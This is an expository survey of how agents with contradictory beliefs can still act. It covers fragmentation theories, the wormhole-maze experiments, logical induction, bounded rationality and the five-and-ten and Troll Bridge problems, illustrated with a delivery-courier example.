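People with contradictory beliefs do not usually drive into rivers, so they must not be drawing all these conclusions. Philosophers and logicians disagree about what stops them.

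### Logics without explosion

A paraconsistent logic is one in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The philosopher David Lewis compares several in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). In one of them, Graham Priest's "logic of paradox", a sentence can be true only, false only, or both true and false. Suppose "the bridge is open" is both, and "driving into the river is the fastest route" is false only. Line 2 of the argument, "the bridge is open or driving into the river is the fastest route", is true because its first half is true. Line 3, "the bridge is not open", is true because "the bridge is open" is also false. Line 4, "driving into the river is the fastest route", is not true. The step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4 is therefore invalid in this logic, because it can lead from true premises to a conclusion that is not true.

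Rejecting this step has a drawback, because the step is ordinary reasoning by elimination. If a parcel is either in the van or at the depot, and it is not in the van, we conclude that it is at the depot. Priest's logic does not guarantee this conclusion, because "the parcel is in the van" might be both true and false.

Priest and Richard Routley think that some sentences, such as "this sentence is false", really are both true and false. Lewis flatly denies this, and admits that he cannot defend his denial against opponents who question so much. He is more sympathetic to the idea that a sentence can be both true and false *according to* a database or a person's beliefs. But he thinks that someone can believe a sentence and also believe its negation without believing the two together. The paraconsistent logics he considers don't allow this, because in them two true sentences always make a true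 conjunction.

A paraconsistent courier would avoid the river but still conclude both that the bridge takes 10 minutes and that it takes 40, which makes it hard to choose what to do. Egan (2021) asks in *Fragmented Models of Belief* how someone would have to act to satisfy their desires if a claim and its negation were both true.

### Reasoning from consistent subsets

Another approach keeps classical logic but restricts the premises. A maximal consistent subset of an agent's beliefs is a consistent set that would become inconsistent if we added any of the agent's other beliefs. Suppose the courier believes that the bridge is open, that it is closed, that the bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed, and that the road takes 20. These beliefs have two maximal consistent subsets. Each includes all the journey times and one of the two beliefs about whether the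 bridge is open. The courier can reason classically within either subset without explosion.

The courier then needs a rule for when the subsets disagree. If it accepts only what follows from both, it can conclude that the road takes 20 minutes but not which route is faster. If it accepts whatever follows from at least one, it can conclude that the bridge is faster and also that the road is faster, provided it never combines the two. Neither rule selects a route, so to act, the courier must use one subset at a time and choose it on grounds other than logic.

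### Lewis's street and railway

Lewis proposes how a person might act on contradictory beliefs. He recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton, New Jersey, ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The beliefs could not all be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south are at least 50 degrees apart.

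Lewis explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent in itself, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's, and both contained his belief that the two were parallel. Since no fragment contained all three beliefs, he never drew absurd conclusions from them. When he put the three together, he changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

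Lewis describes only two fragments, although his three beliefs have three maximal consistent subsets, one for each pair. The belief that the street ran east–west and the belief that the railway ran north–south were never active together, even though they are consistent. Which fragments an agent has depends on how it stores and uses its beliefs, so we cannot work them out from the beliefs alone.

Egan adds some behaviour to the example. Suppose that when someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks if he is on the train. To get from the street to the tracks or back, he always sets off at right angles. Each of these habits makes sense on one of two consistent maps. Egan argues that attributing to Lewis a single map containing all three beliefs would not help explain his behaviour. Someone who really thought that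 Princeton was geometrically impossible might choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometries, and Lewis does neither. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's metaphor of a person's beliefs as an atlas, with different pages guiding the person at different times.

### Beliefs available for some tasks and not others

Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view in the 1980s. He thought that each of a person's actions could be rational, because it was guided by a coherent picture of the world and aimed at something the person wanted, even if no single picture guided them all. Egan adapts one of his examples, in which Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Ron is using one set of beliefs about chess to play and another to talk at the same moment, so a description of his fragments has to mention tasks as well as situations.

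Fragmentation can also explain lapses that involve no lasting contradiction. In another of Egan's cases, a power cut turns off someone's television, and they go upstairs to check their email on the computer. When it does not turn on, they slap their forehead. They knew that the computer needed power but did not use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this view into a decision theory. They represent an agent by an *access table*, which lists the conditions in which the agent chooses and gives a coherent set of credences for each. In condition *c*, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility by the credences for *c*:

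$$EU_c(A) = \sum_o P_{c,A}(o)\,U(o)$$

Here is the courier's access table, with the expected times worked out:

| Belief the planner consults | Credence in "open" | Credence in "closed" | Bridge | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 | 19 minutes | 20 minutes | Bridge |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 minutes | 20 minutes | Road |

The credences in each row add up to 1. We get 1.2 only by adding "open" from the first row to "closed" from the second.

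In the formula, the probabilities depend on the condition but the utilities do not, so the theory can describe an agent that has one goal and contradictory beliefs. Elga and Rayo point out that a fuller theory could also give each row its own utilities. Fragmentation is therefore compatible with a stable goal but does not guarantee one. If we did not know how the courier worked, we would have to find out whether its beliefs, its goals or both varied between rows. The same uncertainty arises for language models, whose answers can change with context. Some philosophers would also ask whether such fragments are separate agents.

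Elga and Rayo mainly aim to do without logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. In their example, Dr. Watson must solve a hard logic problem within seconds to stop a bomb from exploding, and the answer is on a note beside him. It is clearly reasonable for him to look at the note, but the standard theory gives him credence 1 in every logical truth, including the solution, so it implies that looking would be wasted effort.

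Letting Watson's credences be incoherent would not solve this, because nothing would then stop him from being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Requiring him to respect only obvious implications, so that his credence in a claim never exceeds his credence in anything it obviously implies, still demands too much. In a long proof, each line may obviously follow from the one before. If his credence never falls from one line to the next, he must be at least as confident in the last line as in the first, however hard it is to see that the first implies the last. A fragmented Watson can respect each step when he attends to it, without having all the steps available at once.

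### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the inconsistency. He first looks for something in human psychology that fragments could correspond to. Whether people recall a memory depends on how recently they last used it and on what reminds them of it, so they may recall one memory but not another from the same memory system. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even if the same system stores both. The boundaries between fragments would therefore not match the divisions that psychologists have found.

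Defenders could reply that fragments are only a useful model, but Norby thinks the model is then trivial. In the model, a person acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But "active" just means that the fragment guides what the person does, so we learn only that people act on a belief when they act on it. Psychologists could discover what makes people use one belief or another, but then those discoveries would explain the behavior, and we could drop the fragments. A weaker claim, that people act on each of their beliefs in *some* circumstances, does not distinguish beliefs from things we merely go along with. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk as if his tooth is gold to keep the conversation moving, even though I know it isn't.

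Elga and Rayo (2019) respond in *Fragmentation and information access* that an access table is informative if it identifies a pattern. They compare two witnesses to a crime. One confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps the police artist draw a man without a beard. The other does the reverse. Saying that both have contradictory beliefs about the beard does not distinguish them, but their access tables do. Elga and Rayo accept that a table with too many narrow conditions would merely list dispositions. They want conditions detailed enough to capture most of what the agent rationally does, but broad enough to be systematic. Egan agrees that theorists urgently need such a limit, because with enough fragments they could fit any behaviour.

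This reply seems right for the courier, because we can use its two-row table, unlike a list of its past trips, to predict new trips. If roadworks lengthened the road to 30 minutes, the courier would take the bridge whichever row it used, so it would stop switching routes. The reply is less convincing for people, because nobody can look up which belief a person is consulting. Norby's point about the gold tooth also still holds, although it matters less if we only want to predict what an agent will do.

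The theory may also be too simple. Schwarz observes in *Logical omniscience* that a poor chess player can often combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. A player with all the facts in one fragment should see the checkmate coming, while one with each fact in a separate fragment should struggle to combine even two. Schwarz suspects that the real problem is converting stored information into a usable form, which can fail for many reasons.

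### How much consistency an agent needs

An agent can't realistically check all its beliefs for contradictions. A truth table for 100 independent claims has 2^100 rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Cleverer methods can often skip most of the rows, but people and machines have far more than 100 beliefs, and they have to act in the meantime.

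In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker standard, which he called minimal rationality. A minimally rational agent makes some of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants and removes some of the contradictions in its beliefs, but it need not do either completely. If an agent never did either, its beliefs would have so little connection with its actions that we would have no reason to attribute beliefs to it. Elga and Rayo also credit Cherniak with an argument about memory. Creatures like us have to find relevant memories quickly, so we need a small short-term store that we can search and check for consistency without searching everything else. Different circumstances will bring different memories into this store, so we should expect some fragmentation.

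The courier makes the inferences it needs whenever it plans a route. It meets the other half of Cherniak's standard only if it would at some point correct its two credences, for example after an engineer pointed out that they conflict. The standard is vague, since "some" could mean very few, and it does not distinguish important contradictions from trivial ones.

An agent may even do better with a contradiction than without one. Egan argues that if some of an agent's beliefs come from an unreliable source, it can be useful to keep them in a separate fragment where they affect fewer decisions. If the evidence strongly supports a claim, an agent that believes it in some situations and suspends judgement in others is responding to the evidence better than an agent that consistently denies it. It also matters whether the right beliefs are available for the right task, just as a driver in Baltimore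 needs a map of Baltimore but not one of New Brunswick.

The disadvantage is that new evidence may reach one fragment and miss another. If the courier's messaging software receives news that the bridge has reopened, the planner may keep using its old credence. The courier would still have the same goal, but the correct belief in its messaging software would not help it deliver any faster.

Some philosophers think that even an ideally careful person can have inconsistent beliefs. Their usual example is the preface paradox, in which a historian believes every claim in her book but, knowing that historians make mistakes, also believes that at least one is false. In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) denies that any rational beliefs in this case are inconsistent. The historian's credences, at least, can be coherent. If the book makes 100 independent claims and she has credence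 0.99 in each, her coherent credence that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The contradiction appears only if we count a high credence as a belief.

### A maze that fits no ordinary space

*Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people can find their way when what they learn about a place does not fit together. Participants walked around a large room wearing virtual-reality headsets that displayed a hedge maze 11 metres across. The maze had a home position and eight objects, only one of which was visible at a time. For some participants, it also contained two invisible "wormholes". When someone walked through one, the software moved them 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned them by 90 degrees. The views at the two ends matched, so nothing appeared to happen. No ordinary flat map can show such a maze without paths that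 cross.

Twenty people learned the wormhole maze and 19 learned an ordinary maze with the same layout. They explored for eight minutes and then practised walking from home to each object. The practice routes avoided the wormholes, so both groups were shown the objects' true positions in the room. The groups needed about the same amount of practice, 1.77 attempts per object in the wormhole maze and 1.61 in the ordinary one. The researchers excluded people who could not learn their maze in time, seven from the wormhole group and six from the other, so the results describe fairly good navigators.

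Half of each group then had to walk between objects along the paths. The wormhole group made no errors and took a wormhole on 84% of the trips where one offered a shorter route. Their routes averaged 6.4 metres, compared with 12.3 metres for people in the ordinary maze, which had no wormholes.

The others had to take shortcuts. They walked to one object, the maze vanished, and they headed straight for where they thought another object was. Their average error on trips between objects near the wormhole positions was 4 degrees in the ordinary maze and 37 degrees in the wormhole maze. The second figure is close to the 45 degrees that the researchers expected if people relied on what they had learned by going through the wormhole. An error of 37 degrees on a 5-metre walk leaves someone about 3 metres from the target.

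The errors were also inconsistent with one another. People could walk from home to the cactus without difficulty, but when they set out for it from the bookcase, they headed towards a different place. The direction from the cactus to the bookcase should be opposite to the direction from the bookcase to the cactus. In the wormhole group, the two directions were 75 degrees away from being opposite on average, compared with 9 degrees in the ordinary maze. In a second experiment, 11 new participants took shortcuts to sets of three neighbouring objects, and in 66% of cases they reversed the order of two of them. Only one of the 50 participants in the two experiments noticed anything odd.

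Warren and colleagues conclude that people remember a network of paths with rough lengths and angles, and do not fit them into a single map. They suggest that people reset their sense of where they are when they recognise the cactus, so they never discover that it has "moved". But *Metric information in cognitive maps* tested a rival model on the same data, and it also predicted people's behaviour. In this model, people have a single map that is consistent but systematically distorted. If that model is right, the participants' beliefs about the maze were inaccurate but not inconsistent.

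On either account, people reached their targets in a maze that they could not have mapped correctly. They did well when they could follow the paths one stretch at a time, and badly when they had to combine what they had learned into a single direction. Another experiment suggests that some of their success may not depend on knowing distances. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people could usually find the shortest route in impossible mazes, but that the turns that had led to a target before influenced their choices at junctions more than the shortest distance would predict.

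### When the contradiction changes the courier's route

For the courier, we can calculate exactly when the contradiction matters. If the bridge is open with probability *p*, the expected time by the bridge is

$$10p + 40(1 - p) = 40 - 30p$$

If the road takes *R* minutes, the bridge is better when 40 − 30*p* is less than *R*, which means that *p* must be greater than (40 − *R*)/30. The two beliefs lead to different routes only when this threshold falls between 0.5 and 0.7:

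| Road time | Bridge is better if *p* exceeds | Choice at 0.7 | Choice at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5/6 | Road | Road |
| 20 minutes | 2/3 | Bridge | Road |
| 24 minutes | 8/15 | Bridge | Road |
| 30 minutes | 1/3 | Bridge | Bridge |

The contradiction therefore affects the route only if the road takes between 19 and 25 minutes. Suppose it takes 20. If the bridge is open half the time, the second belief is correct, and a planner that uses the first will send the courier over the bridge, which takes 5 minutes longer on average than the road. If the bridge is open 70% of the time, the first belief is correct, and a planner that uses the second will choose the road, which takes only 1 minute longer on average than the bridge. As long as one of the two beliefs is correct, using the other never adds more than 6 minutes on average, whatever the road time. This limit is the difference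 between the credences, 0.2, multiplied by the 30 minutes that a closed bridge adds to the journey.

Removing the contradiction does not always help either. If the road takes 30 minutes and the bridge is in fact closed, the courier arrives after 40 minutes whether it settles on one belief, the other or anything in between.

A contradiction that is harmless in one decision can be harmful in another. If the road takes 30 minutes, the dispatcher can no longer charge the courier for switching back and forth, because the courier prefers the bridge under both beliefs. But if the courier judges the dispatcher's first deal by its first belief and the second deal by its second belief, it will still accept both deals, which together make it 2 minutes late.

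## Theories of rational choice for agents with limited computation

An engineer could reconcile the courier's two credences about the bridge in a few minutes, but nobody could make the courier coherent about everything, because probability theory requires a coherent agent to be certain of every mathematical truth. Researchers have therefore looked for standards that an agent with limited time and memory could meet. The main proposals all allow such an agent to contradict itself, at least for a while.

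### As sure of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes two reasons we might not know what a computer will output. We may not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss we didn't see, and thinking longer won't tell us how the coin landed. Or we may know what the computer is calculating, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but not have worked out the answer. Probability theory handles the first kind of uncertainty well but does not allow the second.

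A coherent agent is never less confident in a claim than in something that implies it. Every mathematical truth follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent must be at least as sure of every mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. For example, it must be at least that sure whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This is the problem of logical omniscience. It also means the agent has no reason to look up anything that follows from what it already knows.

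A sensible person who has not calculated a particular decimal digit would assign a credence of 0.1 to each of the ten possibilities. These credences add up to 1 and appear coherent. However, a bookmaker who has done the calculation can pay this person 10 cents for a bet that is certain to pay $1. Under the classical Dutch book argument, not knowing the result of a calculation therefore counts as incoherence.

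This matters for ordinary decisions too. If the courier has 20 parcels to deliver, the driving times mathematically determine the fastest order, but no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly as the number of stops grows. If the courier knows every driving time correctly but has credence 0.8 that it has found the fastest order, its credences are incoherent.

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another, in which an agent must respect only the implications it has proved. The courier could then be less sure of the digit than of 1 + 1 = 2 until it did the calculation. But this rule doesn't determine what the courier's credence should be before the calculation. Being almost certain, for no reason, that a remote digit is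 a 9 is as acceptable as having a credence of 0.1.

### Judging the program by its results

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid the question of what a limited agent should believe. They point out that a chess program could be designed to find the right move eventually but take 10^50 times too long. An agent could instead try to work out the best use of its thinking time before each decision, but working that out also takes time. They propose to evaluate the agent's whole program by how well it performs on the machine that has to run it. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it is

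$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, **E** is the set of environments it might face, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in those environments. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Some program can therefore always meet the standard.

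For simple tasks, Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best. In one example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With exactly 6 seconds available, it should run only the 5-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so on its own it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 5-second procedure.

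None of these programs needs coherent beliefs. By this standard, the courier's contradiction is a fault only if its computer could run another program that delivers faster. If the contradiction adds an average of one minute per trip, but checking the planner against the messaging software would add two minutes to every trip, the courier is better off with the contradiction.

However, the definition gives little help in finding the best program. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that it moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may face the same difficulties. The definition also does not specify the agent's goal. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it.

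### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues keep credences but relax the Dutch book test. Like de Finetti, they treat credences as prices. Each day, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences.

Traders replace the bookmaker. A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders based on the prices so far. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only traders that run in polynomial time, meaning that a trader's computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. This rules out a trader that wins just by doing vastly more mathematics than the reasoner.

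Nobody may know which of a trader's shares will pay, so the theory values its holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that basic logic and the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. If *T_i* is the trade on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, the possible values are

$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\right) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ not ruled out by day } n \right\}$$

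The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit, so the trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

Suppose the courier posts $0.70 for "the bridge is open" and $0.50 for "the bridge is not open" every day, forever. A trader can repeat the earlier Dutch book and make 20 cents a day without risk, so the courier is not a logical inductor. If the courier instead corrected its prices after a thousand days, the trader's profit would stop at $200, which the criterion allows. It allows any contradiction that the reasoner eventually removes, but not an endless series of new ones that a fast trader could learn to spot.

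Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet this standard. Their algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders, gives them budgets and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

The theory requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, no such price would exist for a sentence like "the price of this sentence today is less than 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. If not, it is false and they should sell it. When orders change gradually, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one does neither at some price in between. As the reasoner meets more sentences of this kind, its prices for them approach 50 cents.

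The criterion implies that the price of each sentence must eventually settle, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The settled prices must also be coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, for example, a trader could buy a share every day and make 10 cents on each.

Logical inductors also learn patterns before they can prove them, which partly answers the question that Hacking's rule left open. If no fast method can predict certain remote digits of pi, the inductor's credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.1. If a fast program produces a stream of true claims that take a very long time to prove, the inductor learns to trust new claims from the program without waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results.

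However, the algorithm is incoherent on every day it runs and becomes coherent only in the limit. On any given day, it assigns a probability above zero to only finitely many sentences, so for infinitely many others it assigns probability 0 to both the sentence and its negation.

We also cannot calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to price a theorem near $1. Suppose a program could compute, for any claim, a date after which its price would stay above 90 cents if the claim is provable, and likewise for 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on. The price of an unprovable claim settles somewhere below $1, so it would eventually be below one of these thresholds after the date given for it. By checking for this while also searching for a proof, we could decide whether any given claim is provable, and no program can do that for arithmetic.

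Logical induction is also not a theory of action, because a logical inductor has no utility function and does not choose which questions to work on. We could add a utility function and have it maximise expected utility, but Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails because the agent would need good predictions about actions it does not take.

### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore start from choices instead of credences. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In round *t* it sees a finite list of options, chooses one, gives an estimate *e_t* of the reward it will receive, and then receives a reward *r_t* between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given.

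The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward *p_t*. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

The second condition, *coverage*, applies to any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must have a reason for rejecting it. There must be a *test set M* of rounds in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends, and the hypothesis's record on those tests,

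$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T}(r_t - p_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. In other words, the agent can go on rejecting an attractive promise only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the hypothesis keeps falling short.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but each one also receives a small allowance, so even a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove is unavoidable.

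#### The bet on pi

Suppose an agent must choose between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent can only choose by calculating the digit, which is probably not feasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is the guaranteed 0.6.

The theory gives this answer for a series of such bets. In round *t* the agent chooses between the 2^*t*-th binary digit of pi and a known amount *x_t*. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and predicts a reward of exactly *x_t*. This prediction is always correct, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least *x_t* from some round onwards.

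Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half, say 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, each test yields 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis's record rises and the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and for any other promise below one half. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of *x_t* and one half, and because the agent may not overestimate, it must receive that much on average. To do so, it must take the digit when *x_t* is below one half and the known amount when *x_t* is above it, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

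If the known amount alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, this policy earns 0.55 per round on average. Always taking the digit or always taking the known amount would earn 0.5. A hypothesis that predicted 0.9 from the digit would overestimate the reward by about 0.4 on every test, and the agent could make these tests so rare that their effect on its average earnings disappears.

#### An offer that depends on the agent's own choice

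The Simplified Adversarial Offer gives an agent two options. The first pays one half. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. No agent can both be logically omniscient and always take the better option. If it knows that it will take the first, the second is worth 1, so it should take the second. If it knows that it will take the second, the second is worth 0, so it should take the first.

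A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this difficulty. The hypothesis "take the first option and expect one half" always predicts its reward correctly, so the agent must eventually average a reward of at least one half. The second option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent actually takes it. The agent therefore takes the first option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, without ever having to decide what the second option would have given.

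#### What the theory guarantees

Oesterheld and colleagues prove this more generally. If the agent can easily identify an option in each round that guarantees at least a certain reward, its average reward in the limit will be at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. A bookmaker therefore cannot keep exploiting an agent that can decline bets. The agent also gets at least the average reward of any option whose results look random to it. Two such agents playing against each other can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

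We can apply this to the courier by defining its reward as 1 − t/40, where t is the trip time in minutes. The road then gives a reward of 0.5, an open bridge 0.75 and a closed bridge 0. Suppose the courier's first belief becomes the hypothesis "take the bridge and expect 0.525", and its second becomes "take the road and expect 0.5". If the bridge is open only half the time, in no pattern that the courier can predict, taking it yields 0.375 on average. The first hypothesis then overestimates the reward by an average of 0.15 per test, and the courier learns to take the road without first having to reconcile its credences.

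The theory does not require the courier to reconcile them afterwards either. If its reward depends only on delivery time, its messaging software can keep telling customers that the bridge is open 70% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could also ensure the kind of coherence that logical inductors approach. Their guarantees hold only in the limit, so the courier could make any finite number of bad deliveries and still meet the criterion.

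#### Where the goal comes from

The theory shows that an agent can do well by a fixed standard without having consistent beliefs. But the environment sets that standard by supplying the rewards. If the environment started to reward slow deliveries, the same agent would learn to be slow and would be just as rational by this theory. The theory therefore assumes a stable goal and does not explain how an agent could have one.

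The agent is also myopic, because the criterion concerns only the reward in the current round. Suppose the courier can either make a delivery or recharge its battery, and recharging earns nothing that day. An agent that meets the criterion will learn to make deliveries until the battery runs out. Its designer could add a reward for recharging, but then the designer would be doing the long-term planning.

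### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a problem that arises even when an agent's beliefs are consistent. The agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its environment, which pays whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

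It seems obvious that the agent will find no such proof and take the $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that *P* would be true if *P* were provable, then it can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument is as follows:

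1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. The agent will then find the proof and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The first half of *P* is therefore true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in classical logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's logic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove *P*.

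The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It has a clear goal and consistent beliefs, and everything it has proved is true, including *P*. But it lacks a sensible prediction of what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take. A world model needs such predictions, and the "if" of classical logic does not supply them. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs an account of "counterpossibles", suppositions that are logically impossible.

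Using probabilities does not remove the problem. If the agent is certain it will take the $5, its probability of taking the $10 is 0, and calculating the expected payoff of taking the $10 requires dividing 0 by 0. Demski and Garrabrant add that a little uncertainty may not help. An agent might be almost sure it will take the left-hand path, and think it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then judge the right-hand path by how well it would do with damaged circuits.

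The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and observe the result. This often works, but taking an action once at random can have different results from taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft but would not hire an applicant who planned to steal.

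A boundedly rational inductive agent would avoid the mistake if it faced the choice repeatedly. Whenever the agent tests the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10", it receives $10, so by the first guarantee its average winnings must approach $10.

### Troll Bridge

Another remedy for the five-and-ten problem is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes that action. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent can then never prove that it will not take an action, which blocks the misleading proof. Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that agents built to avoid these proofs can still find a similar misleading proof.

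An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying on its side. But a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the reason is bad if the agent's logic is inconsistent, since an inconsistent logic can prove anything, including that crossing is a good idea. The agent chooses the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. It can reason as follows:

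1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing leads to a better payoff.
3. My logic would then have proved two different payoffs for something I do, so it would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and I would get −10.

If the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, so it does not cross.

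The refusal is understandable, because an agent that acts only on proof cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. Refusing is harder to defend in a second version, where the agent maximises expected utility, except that it follows the chicken rule and crosses if its probability of crossing is 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. The agent still becomes certain, by much the same argument, that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would refuse even if an explosion reduced utility by only a millionth of a unit instead of 10, although crossing would then be a good bet unless the chance of an explosion was above 99.99999%.

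Experience may not help either. Demski considers an agent that uses a logical inductor's credences and sometimes explores at random. It might cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 per crossing, then find the proof and stop.

One commenter on the essay thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, since an agent that crossed would have to be inconsistent. Demski replies that a chess player should not reject a move just because only a mad player would make it and a mad player would go on to lose. The player has to work out where the move leads before calling it mad. This reply seems right for the second version, in which the agent has no independent reason to think crossing is a mistake.

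Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard a test, and does not claim that such cases are common. In a later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski notes that an agent passes the test easily if its decision theory uses some notion of what would happen if the agent acted differently, separate from what its logic implies about an agent that does so. It is hard to say what that notion should be.

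## What a goal refers to when the world model contradicts itself

A utility function assigns a number to each thing in a set called its domain. For the courier, the domain is the set of delivery times. Decision theorists often use possible worlds instead, each a complete way things could be. An agent's beliefs then narrow these to the worlds in which all the beliefs are true. If the beliefs contradict each other, there are no such worlds, and it is unclear what the agent's utilities are about.

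Not every contradiction causes this problem. The courier's credences in "open" and "closed" add up to 1.2, but an open bridge and a closed bridge are both possible, and its utility function gives a value to each (−10 and −40), so only the credences are wrong. Suppose instead that the courier's goal is to park as close as possible to a customer's door, and its only map shows the same door on both sides of the river. No possible city matches the map, so no parking space on it is the closest to the door. Here the contradiction affects the outcomes the courier is supposed to value.

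Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the standard model, in which an agent's basic values attach to its "concerns", meaning combinations of the things it ultimately cares about. A contradiction about anything else may spoil the agent's plans, but what it values is still well defined. The courier's only concern is delivery time, so its goal is well defined even though it is confused about the bridge.

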